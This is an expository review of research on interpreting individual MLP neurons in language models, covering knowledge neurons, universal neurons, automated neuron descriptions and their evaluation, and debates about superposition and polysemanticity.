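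The bigger weakness is that Geva and colleagues didn't give the students examples for random directions. They argued that a pattern would be unlikely to occur three times in 25 sentences drawn at random, but the top 25 sentences for any direction aren't drawn at random. So the study shows that people can find patterns in the top examples of ordinary neurons, but not that they would find fewer in the top examples of other directions.

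To test the claim about values, Geva and colleagues compared each output vector with the model's vocabulary vectors to find the token it promoted most. They then checked whether this token was the actual next word in the example that activated the neuron most. In layers 1 to 10 it almost never was. From layer 11 the rate rose, but only to 3.5%. Random guessing would be right 0.0004% of the time, but that is a very weak baseline, since always guessing *the* would also do far better. The low rates in early layers may partly reflect the method, which assumes that every layer represents tokens in the same way as the final layer.

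Some neurons fit the account well. One neuron's output vector promoted *part* most, and *part* was the next word in 92% of the neuron's 50 top examples, as in "owing in large part". But this neuron was among the 100 with the most confident outputs, and the promoted token followed at least one of the 50 top examples for only 46 of those 100.

Geva and colleagues also found that a single neuron rarely determines a layer's output. Between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons were active on a typical input. In at least 68% of cases, the token that the layer promoted most was not the top token of any of its neurons. Even with a correct reading of each neuron, explaining the layer's output would therefore require adding up the effects of hundreds of them.

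### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) extended the idea of a memory by looking for neurons that express particular facts. They studied BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words. They wrote each fact as a triple, such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin), and turned it into several differently worded sentences with the answer left blank, such as "The capital of Ireland is __".

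For each sentence, they gave every neuron at the blank an attribution score. If w̄ is the neuron's normal activation and P(w) is the probability of the right answer when the activation is set to w, the score is

Attr = w̄ × ∫₀¹ P′(αw̄) dα

where P′ is the slope of P. In other words, one raises the activation from zero to its normal value in small steps (they used 20) and adds up the changes in probability. As the formula is written, the total is simply P(w̄) − P(0). If the probability of *Dublin* is 0.60 normally and 0.50 with the neuron at zero, the score is 0.10.

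For each sentence, Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored above a fifth of the highest score. To remove neurons that responded only to a particular wording, they then kept those that passed in most of the sentences for the same fact. They started by requiring 70% of the sentences and adjusted that share until the average number of neurons per fact was between two and five. The final average was 4.13, but the procedure largely fixed this figure in advance, so it can't show how many neurons a fact needs.

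Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. When Dai and colleagues instead picked neurons by how active they were, zeroing or doubling them had almost no effect. The zeroing result is partly expected, because the score used to pick knowledge neurons already measures the effect of setting a neuron to zero.

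Dai and colleagues also ran a more independent test on new text. They collected web passages that mentioned both the subject of a fact and the answer, then hid the answer. The average activation of the knowledge neurons was 0.485 on these passages, compared with 0.019 on passages that mentioned only the subject. The neurons for Ireland's capital fired most for sentences that called Dublin the capital, and much less for one that called it an iconic destination.

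They also tried to change facts by editing the output vectors of these neurons, subtracting the old answer's vector and adding eight times the new answer's. The new answer became the model's first choice in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons.

### Do these neurons hold facts or word patterns?

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to grammar. They used sentence pairs that differ in one word, such as "Carl cures those horses" and the ungrammatical "Carl cures that horses". The method picked out one BERT neuron for *these* and *those*, and another for *this* and *that*. Both were in the upper layers, where the method also finds neurons for facts.

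When Niu and colleagues set the plural neuron to zero, words such as *both* and *several* became less likely and most singular words became more likely, as would be expected of a neuron for grammatical number. But *scattered* also became less likely, and it is not a plural word. It can describe a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", though it appears more often with plural ones. They concluded that the neuron follows how often words occur together, not a rule of grammar, and that neurons for facts are probably similar. They propose that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" instead of knowledge.

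They also point out that the edits seldom change the model's answer. Zeroing the grammar neurons reversed its choice between the right and wrong word in at most 5.2% of cases. For facts, they cite an earlier evaluation in which edits to knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.7% and 47.9% of the time, depending on the model and the data set.

The *scattered* example is the more convincing of these arguments. A neuron can contribute to an answer without being able to reverse it, as Shone and Dunlap's results on facts also suggest. But a neuron that makes *Dublin* more likely after words about Ireland's capital would pass most of Dai and colleagues' tests even if it stored nothing we would call a fact.

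Knowledge should also carry over to other wordings. Niu and colleagues checked this with ROME, a related method that edits an MLP layer's weights. They edited GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, to recommend a lawyer for "my toothache", but it still recommended a dentist for "my tooth pain". This tested one editing method, not single neurons, but a claim about stored facts ought to pass the same kind of test.

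### Neurons that recur across models

Olah and colleagues had suggested that similar features form in different networks. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, tested this for single neurons and used the test to search for readable ones. They recorded every neuron's activation on 100 million tokens in five GPT-2 models that had the same design and training data but different random starting weights.

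For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each of the other four with the most closely correlated activations. A correlation of 1 means that two neurons rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means no linear relation. They then subtracted a baseline, which was the best correlation they got after replacing the other model's neurons with random mixtures of neurons from the same layer. A neuron counted as universal if the difference, averaged over the four models, was above 0.5. For example, a neuron with an average best correlation of 0.75 and an average baseline of 0.20 would count as universal, because the difference is 0.55.

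In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed, compared with 4.16% in GPT-2 small. Because the test used an average, a neuron could pass without a match in every model, but a universal neuron's best and worst matches differed by only about 0.1.

The share depends on the cut-off, and Gurnee and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose one. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, repeated the analysis on GPT-2 small with less text. Late in training, 11.3% of neurons passed at a cut-off of 0.4, 5.7% at 0.5 and 2.4% at 0.6. They also report that zeroing all the universal neurons changed the model's predictions a lot, while zeroing all the others changed them very little. The second result is hard to believe without a replication, because the others make up about 94% of the neurons.

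Gurnee and colleagues sorted the universal neurons by running several hundred automatic tests. Each test measured how much of the variation in a neuron's activation a simple label, such as "this token contains a digit", could explain. Neurons in the most common family fire for one particular word or part of a word, and most of them are in the first two layers. This family includes neurons for single letters, covering 18 of the 26. Other neurons fire according to the previous token, for example when it contains a comma, or according to the position in the text regardless of the words. Others fire for grammatical properties such as negation, or for topics such as places in Canada or medical writing.

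Many neurons within a family looked like duplicates, but their weights were rarely almost identical. This may be because they respond to the same common feature but to different rarer ones. If so, a reading based on the common feature would be incomplete for each of them.

Gurnee and colleagues also sorted neurons by their outputs. Some neurons raise the probability of a coherent set of tokens, such as years between 1700 and 2050, while others lower the probability of one, such as tokens with an opening parenthesis. These suppression neurons become much more common in the last few layers. Their existence corrects the key-value account, which had described values only as promoting likely next words. They tend to fire when the next token does belong to the set they suppress, so the text where they fire is a poor guide to their effect.

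One neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium would be hard to interpret from either the text that activates it or the tokens it promotes. Its output vector is unusually large but favours almost no token over any other. Gurnee and colleagues propose that the neuron works through the final normalising step, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Adding a large vector that has little direct effect on the logits makes everything else smaller after rescaling, so the logits move closer together. If two tokens have logits of 4 and 2, the first is about 7.4 times as likely as the second. If both logits are halved, it is about 2.7 times as likely. When Gurnee and colleagues fixed the neuron at high values, the model's predictions became less certain, while the ranking of the correct token hardly changed. In some cases a higher activation had the opposite effect, so the explanation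 may be incomplete.

Gurnee and colleagues took the small share of universal neurons as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for most of what a network does. The matching alone doesn't show this, because a neuron could be readable without having a close match in another model. For example, one model might have a neuron for Canada where another has separate neurons for Canadian cities and Canadian politics.

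The distribution of inputs is somewhat better evidence about the other neurons. For most universal neurons, the weighted sum that enters the nonlinearity is usually negative and occasionally very high, as one would expect of a unit that fires for one specific thing. For the other neurons, it usually follows a bell curve, with no clear separation between "on" and "off", but Gurnee and colleagues didn't try to read those neurons. Apart from the 160 that Geva and colleagues drew at random, nearly all the units in these studies came from a search for striking cases. To learn about typical neurons, researchers would have to describe all of them, which is only practical if a program writes the descriptions.

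## Can descriptions of neurons be written automatically, and do they hold up?

In May 2023, OpenAI published GPT-4's short descriptions of all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL. Nobody could check that many by hand, so Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, also used GPT-4 to grade the descriptions. Most later work builds on their procedure or criticises it.

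### Explaining, simulating and scoring

The procedure has three steps.

1. Run GPT-2 XL over tens of thousands of excerpts, each 64 tokens long, and pick the five that activate the neuron most. Show GPT-4 every token with its activation, rescaled to run from 0 to 10, and ask for a short description.
2. Give GPT-4 the description and new excerpts, without the activations, and have it predict the activation at each token.
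3. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. This is the description's score.

Suppose a neuron fires on days of the week and, a little less strongly, on a time of day that follows one. The table shows invented activations for the five tokens of *We meet on Tuesday morning*, along with the activations predicted from two descriptions of the neuron.

| Token | Actual | Predicted from "days of the week" | Predicted from "days of the week and times of day after them" |
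|---|---|---|---|
| We | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| meet | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| on | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| morning | 6 | 0 | 5 |

The actual activations average 3, and the first description's predictions average 2. We subtract each column's average from its entries, multiply the two columns token by token, and add the products to get 6 + 6 + 4 + 40 − 6 = 50. Dividing by √(56 × 80), where 56 and 80 are the columns' sums of squared deviations, gives a correlation of 0.75. The same calculation gives 0.97 for the second description. The square of the correlation is the share of the variance in the activations that the predictions explain, so the first description explains 56% and the second 94%. Halving every prediction would not change the correlation, because correlation does not depend on scale.

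Bills and colleagues also had a score that takes the rest of the model into account. They replaced the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved. They then compared this with the movement when they replaced the activations with the neuron's average:

ablation score = 1 − (movement with simulated activations) / (movement with the average)

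If the probabilities change by 0.002 with the simulated activations and by 0.010 with the average, the score is 0.8. Calculating this score takes a lot of computing. According to *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation instead, after finding that it was a reasonable substitute.

### Most descriptions scored badly

*Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024) reports that the average score was only 0.15. About 5,200 neurons, or 1.7%, had a description that explained more than half of the variance, which corresponds to a correlation above about 0.71. According to OpenAI's announcement of the work, also titled *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, over 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8, but most of these were not very interesting. Scores were lower in later layers and fell steeply when Bills and colleagues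 described the neurons of larger models.

A low score can have several causes. The neuron may have no short description. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that some neurons fired on "five or six different things with no discernible pattern". But GPT-4 may also have missed a pattern, described it too broadly, or written a good description and then simulated the neuron badly. People wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did, though theirs scored low too. Scores rose when GPT-4 thought up possible counterexamples and revised its description after seeing how the neuron responded to them.

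GPT-4's weaknesses probably don't explain most of the low scores, because the same procedure worked much better on directions chosen to suit it. In layer 10, where neurons averaged 0.147, Bills and colleagues started from random directions. They had GPT-4 describe a direction and predict its activations, adjusted the direction to fit the predictions better, and repeated. The resulting directions averaged 0.718, higher than about 98.5% of neurons. The comparison favours the directions, since the search optimised the same score, but it shows that GPT-4 could describe and simulate a unit well if the unit was simple enough.

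### The interpretability illusion

Both the descriptions and their scores rely heavily on the excerpts from one body of text that activate a neuron most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) that such excerpts can suggest a clear meaning that disappears in other text.

Researchers ran BERT on about 625,000 sentences from four data sets and looked at the 768 numbers that its last layer gives for a marker at the start of each sentence. In questions from the website Quora, the sentences that activated number 221 most were about the meaning of songs. In one set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with a date and described an event. In novels, the top sentences described people taking things out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Anyone who had looked at only one of these data sets would have found a convincing interpretation that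 did not fit the others.

Bolukbasi and colleagues then had pairs of annotators look for a shared pattern in sets of ten sentences, without telling them whether the sentences were top examples or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for single coordinates, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the sets of random sentences. Across the four data sets, a coordinate had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

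They suggest three causes. The first is that the data sets occupy different regions of BERT's space, so the most extreme sentences in one data set have little to do with those in another. The second is that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences farthest out in any direction often resemble each other, whether or not the direction means anything. The third is that the annotators differed widely in how many patterns they found, from about one for every two sets of sentences to more than one per set.

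A few unusual sentences also appeared repeatedly among the top examples. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was a top example for 56 of the 768 coordinates, and the most distant 1% of the Quora sentences made up 48% of all top examples. But the illusion persisted without these outlying sentences.

Bolukbasi and colleagues call their 768 numbers neurons, but they are coordinates of the residual stream, not MLP neurons. The near-tie between 80% and 82% is therefore roughly what the privileged-basis argument predicts, and it is weak evidence on whether MLP neurons do better than random directions. The warning about top examples applies more generally, because the second cause could affect any direction in a space where similar texts lie close together. Some meanings did hold up, since for 1.9% of coordinate-word pairs, far more than chance would produce, the word's frequency changed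 steadily with the activation in all four data sets.

Top examples can mislead even within a single data set. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 10 on song titles and 4 on dates. If a million tokens contain ten song titles and a thousand dates, the neuron's top ten examples will all be song titles, but dates will account for 4,000 of its total activation of 4,100.

One precaution is to mix several kinds of text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) checks that each neuron's top examples come from at least two parts of the Pile, a large collection of varied texts. This rules out an interpretation that holds only for text from one source, such as Quora, but it wouldn't reveal the dates in the example above.

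### False positives, false negatives and causal effect

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of GPT-4's highest-scoring neuron descriptions, drawn at random from the about 1,700 that scored at least 0.8. For each description, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit it, then put these into sentences and checked whether the neuron fired. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether that text fit the description.

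Huang and colleagues found that the neurons fired on 64% of the text that fit their descriptions (the precision), and that 50% of the text that activated the neurons fit the descriptions (the recall). The F1 score, which combines the two, averaged 0.56, compared with zero when the researchers paired the descriptions with random neurons. One neuron described as "days of the week" fired on a sentence with *Wednesday* and on one about Philadelphia, but not on one with *Thursday*.

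Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing. This makes the recall figure somewhat harsh, because GPT-4 wrote the descriptions to fit strong activations. It also makes the precision figure lenient, yet the neurons had no positive activation on over a third of the text that fit their descriptions.

The original scores did not reflect these errors because Bills and colleagues tested each description on five excerpts from the neuron's top activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is described as firing on "years 2000 and 2001". The top excerpts all contain "2000", so the description fits them. The mistake shows only if a random excerpt contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand does, the chance that at least one of five will is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, so the wrong description would almost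 always get a perfect score.

Huang and colleagues tested causal effects by swapping activations between prompts. For example, they could record the activations of a group of neurons on "The year after 2000 is" and insert them while the model processes "The year after 2023 is". If the neurons represent the year, the model should now answer 2001. They ran these tests for numbers, verbs, time expressions and places, which together cover about 80,000 of the descriptions.

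Neurons chosen by their descriptions had about as much effect as random neurons, except for numbers, where the descriptions did better than chance. Neurons had far more effect when Huang and colleagues chose them by measuring directly which ones fired on the relevant words. In the first layer, the top 20% by this measure accounted for 80% of the effect.

Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour, and they take this as a sign that neurons are the wrong unit. That seems too strong, since a neuron can contribute to an answer without deciding it. The evidence against GPT-4's descriptions is stronger, because some neurons did have a causal role in these tasks, and a simple measurement found them while the descriptions mostly failed to.

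Part of the trouble is that English descriptions can be vague. More than 30% of them contain the phrase "related to", and it's unclear whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers *mozzarella*. Huang and colleagues suggest that a formal language, such as a programming language, might work better. That would make predictions precise, but it's hard to see how to write a program for many of the topics that neurons respond to.

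A score of 0.8 is good evidence that a description picks out much of the text on which a neuron fires most strongly. It doesn't establish that the neuron fires on everything the description covers, that it ignores everything else, or that the model uses it for that concept. The score may not even depend on anything the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) report in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that automated scores for learned features often fail to distinguish a trained model from one with random weights.

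### Training the describer

Choi, Huang and colleagues at the research lab Transluce described every MLP neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), with separate descriptions for positive and negative activations. They used the examples that activated each neuron most strongly in either direction, drawn from both web pages and chat conversations. The positive and negative descriptions were sometimes related. For example, one neuron's most negative activations were on places in the Pacific Northwest, and its most positive were on mentions of the east.

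Their most effective change was to write many descriptions of each pole and keep the best. For one neuron, five attempts scored between 0.01 and 0.86. The worst was "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", and the best was a list of word fragments such as "ab", "LAB" and "CAB". They then trained the describer on the winning descriptions and used it to write 25 candidates per pole. They also trained a small model as the simulator, which cut the cost to about 4.6 cents per neuron.

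On 100 random neurons, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for descriptions by one of the researchers, who could revise them after seeing their scores. With a larger simulator that had no special training, the scores were 0.38 and 0.34. People no longer seem to describe neurons better than automatic methods do, at least by this measure.

The drop from 0.61 to 0.38 comes entirely from the simulator, since the neurons and descriptions were the same. Choi and colleagues warn that a trained simulator may learn links between wording and activations that a human reader wouldn't see. For this reason, and because the models and texts differ, the rise from 0.15 to 0.61 doesn't measure how much more readable Llama's neurons are. Scores also followed a different pattern across layers, falling up to layer 11 and then rising again, so later layers aren't always harder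 to describe.

Choi and colleagues tested the descriptions on 20 top examples and five random excerpts per pole, so their test still has the gap in coverage that Huang and colleagues had pointed out. Choi and colleagues also noticed "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible.

### Splitting a neuron before describing it

If a neuron responds to several things, a single short description has to be vague or leave something out. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) therefore writes several descriptions for each neuron. GPT-4o first describes at length the texts that activate the neuron most strongly, then splits that description into single conditions, such as "fires on the word *Select* in code". A clustering program groups conditions with similar wording. GPT-4o then rewrites one description per group up to five times, each time using the scores of earlier versions.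 Goodfire, an interpretability company, has also used AI agents to write descriptions.

Liu and colleagues found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 senses per neuron in the layers they studied in Llama-3.1-8B, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. The rewriting raised average scores, which ranged from 0.33 to 0.60 across models and layers before it and from 0.39 to 0.66 after. They compared their descriptions with those from Transluce's method only through examples, so it's unclear which predict better.

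The number of senses is a doubtful measure of polysemanticity. For one Llama neuron, the final list has six entries, including "#" at the start of a Python comment, the first character of a comment line, faulty code and unfinished code. A programmer might well count only two or three meanings. Geva and colleagues' count of 3.6 patterns per neuron had the same problem. Liu and colleagues also studied only the 200 neurons in each layer that fired most often, which may well respond to a wider range of text than most neurons do.

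In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) split the neuron's weights instead. Their method, ROTATE, compares a weight vector with the model's vector for each vocabulary token, which gives one number, z, per token. It then calculates the kurtosis of these numbers, the average of ((z − mean) / standard deviation)⁴, which is high when a few tokens stand out from the rest. For example, the kurtosis is about 98 if one token in a hundred has the value 10 and the others 0, but only 1 if half have the value 1 and half −1. Neurons that earlier researchers had linked to a single concept tended to have high kurtosis. In Llama-2-7B, the median such neuron ranked above 90% of random neurons from the same layers.

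ROTATE searches for a vector v that has high kurtosis but still points roughly the same way as w, by minimising

L = −λ log(1 + kurtosis of v) + 1 − cos(w, v)

where λ sets the balance between the two aims and cos(w, v) is 1 when the vectors point the same way. The method then masks the tokens that stand out most, so that the next search has to find something else, and repeats this 50 times. Avrahamy and colleagues call the resulting vectors vocabulary channels. Finding them requires no text, although describing them does, because the describer sees each channel's top examples as well as its top tokens.

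To test each channel's description, Avrahamy and colleagues had a language model write 40 texts that fit it and 40 that didn't. A channel passed if the fitting texts activated the neuron significantly more on average. Between 46% and 71% passed, depending on the model and layer, compared with 17% to 25% for a random baseline. When they removed a single channel from a neuron's weights, the neuron's activation fell to nearly zero on inputs that matched that channel and barely changed on others. The fall is partly a result of the method, since they matched each input to the channel closest to it in direction, but the small change on other inputs suggests that the channels are separate.

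Finally, they merged the channel descriptions into one description for each pole and compared these with Transluce's on 150 neurons. A language model judged which description better explained why the neuron had fired on a given text. On texts that ranked between 100th and 500th by activation, it chose ROTATE's in 63% to 69% of comparisons. This supports the idea that weights can reveal meanings that don't appear in the very top examples, though the 500th strongest activation in a large corpus is still strong. A description merged from dozens of channels may also win because it mentions more things. The judge saw only texts on which the neuron had fired, so the test didn't penalize descriptions that also covered texts on which it wouldn't fire.

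## Why do many neurons respond to things that seem unrelated?

Splitting a neuron's description into several senses doesn't explain why training would make one neuron respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Since *Zoom In*, the usual explanation has been superposition, in which features share neurons because the network has too few neurons for them. In October 2026 Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, argued that this explanation was mistaken. Polysemanticity is an observation, so neurons can be polysemantic even if superposition is the wrong explanation for it.

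### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that superposition arises in very small networks trained on invented features. They assume that each feature has a direction, and that the network adds up the directions of the features present, each multiplied by its strength. If there are more features than dimensions, the directions can't all be perpendicular, so reading off one feature also picks up a little of the others. This is called interference.

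Their networks compress a list of feature values, x, into a shorter list, h, and then try to recover the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W is the direction for feature i, and b holds one constant per feature. Each feature is zero with a fixed probability, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

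For example, suppose three features, A, B and C, share two dimensions. Their directions have length 1 and are 120 degrees apart, and b is zero. The cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5, so a feature of strength 1 reads as 1 on its own direction and as −0.5 on each of the other two.

| Features present | Reading for A, B, C | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
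| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only A is present, ReLU removes the interference and the network recovers A perfectly. When A and B are both present, it recovers only half of each, and when all three are present, their directions cancel out.

The network could instead give A and B perpendicular directions and drop C. The better option depends on how often the features occur together. Suppose each feature is present with probability p, independently of the others, and always has strength 1. If the network drops C, its best guess for C is always p, and its average squared error is p(1 − p). With overlapping directions, the squared error is 0.5 when two features are present and 3 when all three are, so the average is 1.5p² + 1.5p³.

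| p | Error with all three overlapping | Error with C dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| 1/3 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 1/10 | 0.0165 | 0.09 |
| 1/100 | 0.00015 | 0.0099 |

For features present one time in a hundred, overlapping is about 65 times better than dropping some of them. A dropped feature causes an error every time it appears, while overlapping features cause errors only when they appear together, which rare features seldom do.

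Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern in trained networks. One experiment used 20 features and five dimensions, with each feature 30% less important than the one before. A network without the ReLU always kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. The network with the ReLU did the same when the features were always present. As they made the features rarer, it represented more of them, at first in pairs that pointed in exactly opposite directions and later in more complicated arrangements. The less important features began to overlap first. The results were similar with 80 features and 20 dimensions.

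ReLU alone removes only negative interference. If five features are evenly spaced in the plane, neighbours are 72 degrees apart, and a feature with value 1 adds about 0.31 to each neighbour's reading. The network can learn a negative bias b, which pushes small positive readings below zero so that ReLU removes them. Large networks also have far more room for features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, for any fixed amount of allowed overlap.

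### From the toy network to real neurons

Applying this to MLP neurons takes another step. No nonlinearity acts on the compressed list h, so its entries aren't neurons with a privileged basis, and h is more like the residual stream. Each entry of x′ does have a ReLU and stands for one feature. The toy network could therefore be seen as monosemantic neurons reading features out of a crowded residual stream.

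Superposition can explain polysemantic neurons only if a layer computes more features than it has neurons. Elhage and colleagues also trained small networks that did this for a simple function, the absolute value. They suggested that real networks may be noisy imitations of much larger ones in which every feature has its own neuron. But they thought it very unclear how far their results would generalise.

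A later toy network seemed to be another example because it appeared to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces the network's good score to a noisy residual stream that mixed the inputs, an unintended effect of the design. The advantage grew with the amount of mixing and vanished without it. This doesn't affect the absolute-value result, but it's a reason to be careful about inferring superposition from a good score.

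### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A layer can have polysemantic neurons even when it has enough neurons to give each feature its own. For example, a layer might have two gated neurons and two features, dogs and invoices. Dogs add 1 to both neurons, while invoices add 1 to one neuron and subtract 1 from the other. Both neurons respond to both features, but the two feature directions are perpendicular, so a 45-degree rotation would give each feature its own axis. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread treats this as a trivial kind of distributed representation because a rotation leaves the geometry unchanged, but it still matters to someone trying to read the neurons.

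The privileged basis should discourage such arrangements, but perhaps only weakly. If dogs and invoices almost never appear in the same text, the misalignment rarely causes an error that training could correct. A neuron's random starting weights might also happen to favour two features. If those features rarely appear together, training would do little to separate them, even if other neurons were free.

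Some neurons may respond to two things because they combine them. For example, a network can multiply x and y by calculating ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4, which for 3 and 2 gives (25 − 1) / 4 = 6. A neuron that computes (x + y)² responds to both inputs. A researcher who varied one input at a time might call it polysemantic, even though the layer handles only two features. Claflin proposes in *Feature Integration Spaces* that language models encode such combinations alongside the features themselves. A neuron that responds to "late" and to "party" may be computing how the two words combine.

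A neuron may also stand for a property that the observer hasn't noticed. A neuron for stripes would fire for zebras, deckchairs and toothpaste, which seem unrelated until someone thinks of stripes. This is composition, in which a network represents each thing by properties it shares with others. In superposition, by contrast, the things that activate a neuron may have nothing in common.

All of these explanations assume that a feature is a direction and that a stronger feature lies further along it. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives evidence that directions in language models don't always work this way. Hewitt found a steering vector that made a model perform any of four tasks, such as writing with negative sentiment, depending on how strongly it was added. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steered for one task but whose sum steered for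 an unrelated third. If neurons behaved like this, a neuron's meaning could be different at an activation of 2 than at an activation of 8.

Hewitt trained these vectors for the purpose, so they show what a model can be made to do with a direction. It's less clear that models use directions this way on their own. Hewitt disagrees, and sees no reason to call vectors from other methods more natural.

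### Cammarata's reinterpretation of the vision evidence

Cammarata argues that the image neurons that led him and the rest of the field to accept superposition have more ordinary explanations. He made this argument in an informal essay and calls it a working hypothesis.

He argues that the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape, a property that cats and cars share but researchers hadn't noticed. This doesn't explain why the images optimised for the neuron contain whiskers and car fronts, since a plain V should be enough for a pure V detector. Researchers could easily test the claim by drawing V shapes, as they did with curves, and comparing the neuron's response to them with its response to cats and cars.

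His other example is a circuit he and Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread over several dog neurons. He now thinks the circuit groups cars and dogs by pose, and he reports that no later neuron uses the combination. The second point counts more against superposition, because storing a feature that way is only useful if something can retrieve it. He has never seen another circuit like it and knows of no published example.

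For most of the remaining mixtures, he proposes a process called recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one meaning and develops others from it during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might well think "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated.

This explanation is risky because a chain of associations can link almost any two things. It's convincing when someone has watched the intermediate steps appear during training, as Cammarata says he now can. A chain thought up afterwards would be much weaker evidence.

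His main experimental evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, which he blames mostly on an architecture that made the later layers overflow. He then trained a version of the same size on the same data, with newer design features that help deep layers learn, and found 99–100% of its last layer's neurons easy to interpret. He also retrained the original design and followed the least readable neurons he could find, which were growing into neighbouring concepts rather than arbitrary ones.

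Cammarata trained the improved design across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that it was readable at every size. Small versions had one neuron that responded to many kinds of car, while larger versions had several neurons that responded to specific cars.

This is probably his best evidence, because superposition predicts a different result. In the toy networks, rare features start to overlap when there isn't enough room. Most of what distinguishes ImageNet's classes is rare, so a small classifier should have had more unrelated features on each neuron, but its neurons became less specific instead.

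The result may not hold for language models, which have to represent far more names, facts and phrases than a classifier needs to tell 1,000 classes apart. A language model could have too few neurons to represent each one separately, even though a classifier has enough. Cammarata, however, thinks their neurons are similarly clean, and estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function.

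Some evidence also suggests that the original InceptionV1 had readable features that didn't line up with neurons. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that rebuild a layer's activations from a few active units out of a large learned set. Some of these units were curve detectors that filled gaps left by the single neurons. The autoencoders also split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner parts. These results fit superposition but could also occur without it. For example, if two neurons detect curves at neighbouring angles, the network could represent an angle in between by activating both.

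### Superposition in the residual stream only

The toy network suggested that features overlap in the residual stream and single neurons read them out. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) says she believes typical language models work roughly this way. She limits the claim to well-trained models close to full capacity, since a model with spare capacity wouldn't need superposition anywhere.

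One of Linsefors's reasons is that superposition everywhere would cause too much noise. For example, if 100 other features are active and each overlaps with the one being read by 0.05, with a random sign, their combined interference is typically 0.05 × √100 = 0.5, or half the size of the signal. A neuron that detects only one thing can filter out much of this noise by firing only for strong inputs. If the neurons were also in superposition, they would add more noise at every layer. The model could use some of its capacity to correct the errors, but she thinks this would probably not be worth it.

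The residual stream also has a much greater need for compression. Llama-3.1-8B has 112 neurons for every coordinate of the stream.

Linsefors's remaining reason is that VPD, a Goodfire method for breaking a model's weights into subcomponents, finds fewer active subcomponents in the MLP layers than there are neurons. Superposition would require more subcomponents than neurons. The strength of this evidence depends on how well VPD finds subcomponents that the model rarely uses, because superposition is most worthwhile for rare features.

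She also considers the objection that language models seem to know more facts than they have neurons. Composition might explain this. There are 190 ways to choose two neurons out of 20, so 20 neurons could distinguish 190 facts if each fact corresponded to a pair of active neurons. If we call each fact a feature, 190 features share 20 dimensions, which is superposition. But if the features are the neurons' own meanings, such as "Ireland" and "capital city", there are only 20 of them and every neuron is monosemantic. Elhage and colleagues admit that they have no definition of "feature" they are confident about, so part of this disagreement may be about what the word means.

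Other researchers still hold that superposition affects neurons too. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, assume that each neuron contributes to several features in ways that depend on the context, but their experiments study a problem in the residual stream. When many features share the residual stream, two unrelated features can appear strongly connected because their directions overlap. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, many of the apparent connections between learned features went unused across millions of tokens. Linsefors would expect this too, so it doesn't help decide between the two views.

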